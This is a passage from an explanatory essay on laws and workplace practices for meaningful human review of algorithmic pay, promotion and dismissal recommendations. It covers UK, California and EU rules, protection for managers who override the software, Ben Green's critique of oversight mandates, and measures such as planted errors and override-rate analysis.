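Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Employers may make such decisions as long as they tell the person affected and let her respond, contest the decision and have a human step in. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

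California has the most specific definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulations, which also protect employees, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the text quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), a human is involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision on that basis. Companies must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*.

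| Law | When a person has decided | What follows if nobody has | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The review is more than symbolic, and the score does not determine the result | A ban, with three exceptions | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | There is meaningful human involvement | Permission with safeguards, and tighter limits for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
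| California privacy regulations | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Duties to give notice and information, and usually an opt-out or an appeal | 1 January 2027 |

The manager at the insurance company would pass California's test when she offers her analyst 4%, provided she understands what a 40% flight risk means. A manager who accepts twenty recommendations after spending no more than ten seconds on each would fail because she hasn't analyzed them. Once a manager has used the two refusals her adherence target permits, she arguably has no authority to change the next decision, so the target might bring the company back under the rules it thought it had escaped. No court seems to have considered this.

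Employers have a strong incentive to make human involvement meaningful. Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations* points out that doing so takes even sophisticated AI tools outside the state's automated-decision rules. The National Law Review expects the reviewing to fall on fairly senior people as a result. A careful manager gives employees a better decision, but they then have fewer rights to see the software's output about them. The GDPR creates a similar trade-off, because it guarantees an explanation of the software's logic only for automated decisions.

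### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes systems used for hiring, promotion, dismissal and evaluating performance as high-risk even when they only advise, so its duties still apply when a person makes the final decision.

The supplier's duties come first. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate, to:

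- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

The employer, which the Act calls a deployer, must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Because the system generates these logs automatically, they may record that a manager clicked "override" but not why.

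Employers were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but they now have until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private insurer could therefore keep using an old flight-risk model for years without these duties. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Employers used to have to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

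It is unclear how anyone would prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer recognises automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does too little about software design and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. They want technical standards to refer to current research, and employers as well as suppliers to be held responsible for the bias.

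This criticism seems right. In the American hiring experiment, biased recommendations influenced even participants who thought the recommendations were poor, so knowing that advice may be bad is not much protection against it. A manager with nine reviews due on Friday needs time to do them more than she needs training on automation bias. The Act usually requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, but there is no such rule for dismissing someone.

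Many companies will probably try to comply by producing a document. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart may show who has authority, but not whether they have ever used it or what happened to them when they did.

### Protection for the person who overrides

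Articles 14 and 26 give a manager the power to override but do not forbid her employer from punishing her for using it. In the threshold model, training does not reduce *o*, her penalty for overriding good advice, but a ban on retaliation would do so directly.

Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on platform work, requires companies to have enough people overseeing automated decisions about workers. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do it, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing this work. A human must also make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account.

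The directive covers companies such as Uber that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website. An insurer with salaried claims handlers would not normally be covered. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and regulators can fine companies that breach the directive's rules on algorithms up to the GDPR's upper limit.

Even on a platform, it is unclear how far the protection reaches. It applies to people whom the company has charged with oversight and evaluation, which describes Uber's risk team better than a line manager who declines a recommendation. Withholding a bonus from a reviewer with a low adherence rate looks like adverse treatment, but an employer may say that she failed to earn it. It will also be hard for a reviewer to prove that she was punished for disagreeing. If a platform dismisses a driver who has complained,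 and he can show facts that suggest retaliation, the company generally has to prove that it had another reason, but the directive does not shift the burden of proof in this way for reviewers.

A law can forbid punishing managers for overriding algorithmic advice and still let employers discipline them for favouritism or for making up a reason. This would address employers' fair objection that, if every manager were protected, one could override sound advice to reward a friend and call it oversight. The employer would have to show what was wrong with the manager's decision, and showing that she rarely follows the advice would not be enough. Directors could still coach managers and ask for their reasons, since that is not punishment.

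In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workplaces. The Commission can refuse but must explain why. Linklaters' *Platform Work Directive* suggests that employers outside platform work may use the directive's AI provisions anyway. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025 to restrict discipline and dismissal by software alone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

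Some managers are protected by laws written for other purposes. An American employer may not punish someone for opposing what she reasonably believes is illegal discrimination. A manager who writes that the model marks women down for maternity leave therefore has a much better claim than one who opposes a raise because the employee shouts at trainees, even if both are right. Some American courts also refuse this protection to managers whose objections were only part of their ordinary jobs. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but declining to give a 10% raise probably doesn't count as a report. A manager who only thinks the software has misjudged someone usually has no special protection anywhere.

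### Could human review make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
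2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and can bring in biases of their own.
3. A rule requiring oversight therefore does little to prevent harm.
4. It still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems that they could not otherwise defend.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the screen, and those who built or bought the system escape it.

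In Green's view, a useless reviewer can be worse than none, because without a reviewer the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself. A private employer's assurance that managers have the last word could likewise let it avoid defending its algorithm.

Green's second step is too general for talent recommendations. A manager often knows things about her staff that aren't in the software's data, and the spare-parts merchants showed that such knowledge can improve on an algorithm. But his point still holds for a manager who has just taken over her department.

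The Uber ruling counts against part of the fourth step. Uber cited its human reviewers in its defence, but the appeal court rejected that defence in three of the four cases. So a legal requirement of human review can expose a bad system as well as excuse it, if a court demands evidence of what the reviewers did. But the litigation took years, the drivers had already lost their accounts, and most employees will never take a case that far.

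Green is not proposing to remove the human, which some might argue would be worse for the person affected because no one would be there to listen. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, show with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review. A private employer could do much the same before buying the software by presenting its case to its staff's representatives. It would then have to test whether its managers catch mistakes.

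### Measures that help

**The manager records her own view first.** She enters a figure for the analyst's raise before she sees the software's, so anyone reading the log can see how far the advice moved her. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them answer first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

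Managers who have to record their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice may stick to that judgment even when the advice is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who gave their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it. The measure therefore suits an employer whose managers defer too much, but could backfire where managers already ignore good advice. It also doesn't stop a manager from typing 0% every time to get to the next screen.

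**She gives reasons for agreeing too.** If only overrides need a reason, the effort *k* counts against overriding alone. When both choices need one, *k* appears on both sides and cancels out, so she overrides if

*p* > *o* ÷ (*o* + *f*).

With *o* at 4, *f* at 1 and *k* at 0.5, her threshold falls from 90% to 80%. The remaining gap comes from the harsher penalty for bad overrides, which no form can change. The company can save effort by asking for reasons in a random fifth of all cases, as long as it samples acceptances and overrides at the same rate. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the experiments on accountability. Managers may also paste in stock phrases, or have a chatbot write a plausible paragraph about any employee in seconds. An answer to a short question about a fact that isn't on the screen would be harder to fake.

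**She has the time and the authority.** Reviewing forty recommendations a year for fifteen minutes each takes ten hours, which is not much for decisions about people's pay, but the recommendations tend to arrive in the same fortnight. Poland's job centres show what can happen when staff are short of both time and authority, but they don't show that providing both is enough. An employer can at least check whether managers' authority is real by looking for overrides that cost it money and still went through. If HR reverses every such override, managers don't have the authority that the policy document says they have.

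**The company plants errors in the recommendations.** Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Managers who use good recommendation software rarely see a wrong recommendation, so they are likely to miss more of the errors that do occur.

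An HR department cannot copy the airports exactly, because a manager with nine staff would spot an invented tenth. It could instead alter a fact, such as changing "4 months in grade" to "26 months", and see whether she notices. The system would have to stop the resulting decision from taking effect and tell her about the test immediately afterwards. Five tests are enough to identify someone who never looks, because a manager who catches half of all errors would miss all five only about 3% of the time. Managers should know in advance that the company does this, or they will reasonably feel tricked. They may also start to blame real mistakes on the test. Direct evidence from personnel decisions is hard to find.

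**Someone looks into very low override rates.** Suppose 10% of recommendations are bad. A manager who accepts her first 20 may have done nothing wrong, since there is a 12% chance that none of them was bad. If she accepts 100 in a row, the chance that none was bad is about 0.003%, and a reviewer should read some of those cases before warning her. If the warning comes first, managers will learn to override something harmless every few weeks to avoid one.

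### Why no override rate proves that review is real

A company might hope to skip all this and choose a healthy override rate. But the rate mixes three things that it cannot see separately. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *c* the share of those that managers catch, and *w* the share of good recommendations that they wrongly reject. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

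Suppose managers reject 2% of recommendations and never reject good advice. If 2% of recommendations are bad, managers are catching all of them. If 20% are bad, managers are catching one in ten, and 18% of all their decisions are mistakes. The dashboard shows the same 2% rejection rate in both cases. A change in the rate is also ambiguous, because it should fall when the vendor fixes the model but will also fall when managers get tired.

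Regulators face this problem too. If the Dutch authority expects reviewers to overturn decisions, a platform with very accurate software may look worse than one with poor software whose reviewers overturn many decisions. Once employers believe that regulators want overrides, some will set a quota for them, which managers can game much as participants in the photograph experiment gamed their bonus.

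A company can estimate *c* by planting errors, at least for the kinds of mistake it thinks to plant. It can get a rough estimate of *e* and *w* from a blind second review of a random sample. Once it has all three estimates, the override rate adds almost no information.

### An appeal for the employee

The employee usually has the most reason to look for a mistake, and she knows whether she really spent 26 months in the same grade. Under the platform directive, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision an automated system made or supported, then request a review and get a written answer within two weeks. Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, notes that the company must correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't. In California, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, the person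 who hears an appeal must understand the software's output and have authority to change the decision.

An employee can appeal only if she knows there is something to appeal against. The trainer at the insurance company is unlikely to learn that the software proposed a raise for her better-paid colleague and nothing for her. Few appeals may therefore mean that staff are content, or that nobody told them about the recommendations. The company could tell every employee once a year what the software recommended for her, including when it recommended nothing, and what her manager did in response.

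The appeal can also fail in the same way as the original decision. If a senior manager opens the file and sees the score, the recommendation and a colleague's approval, she has three reasons to agree before she has heard the employee. She would do better to hear the employee and write down what she thinks before opening the file.
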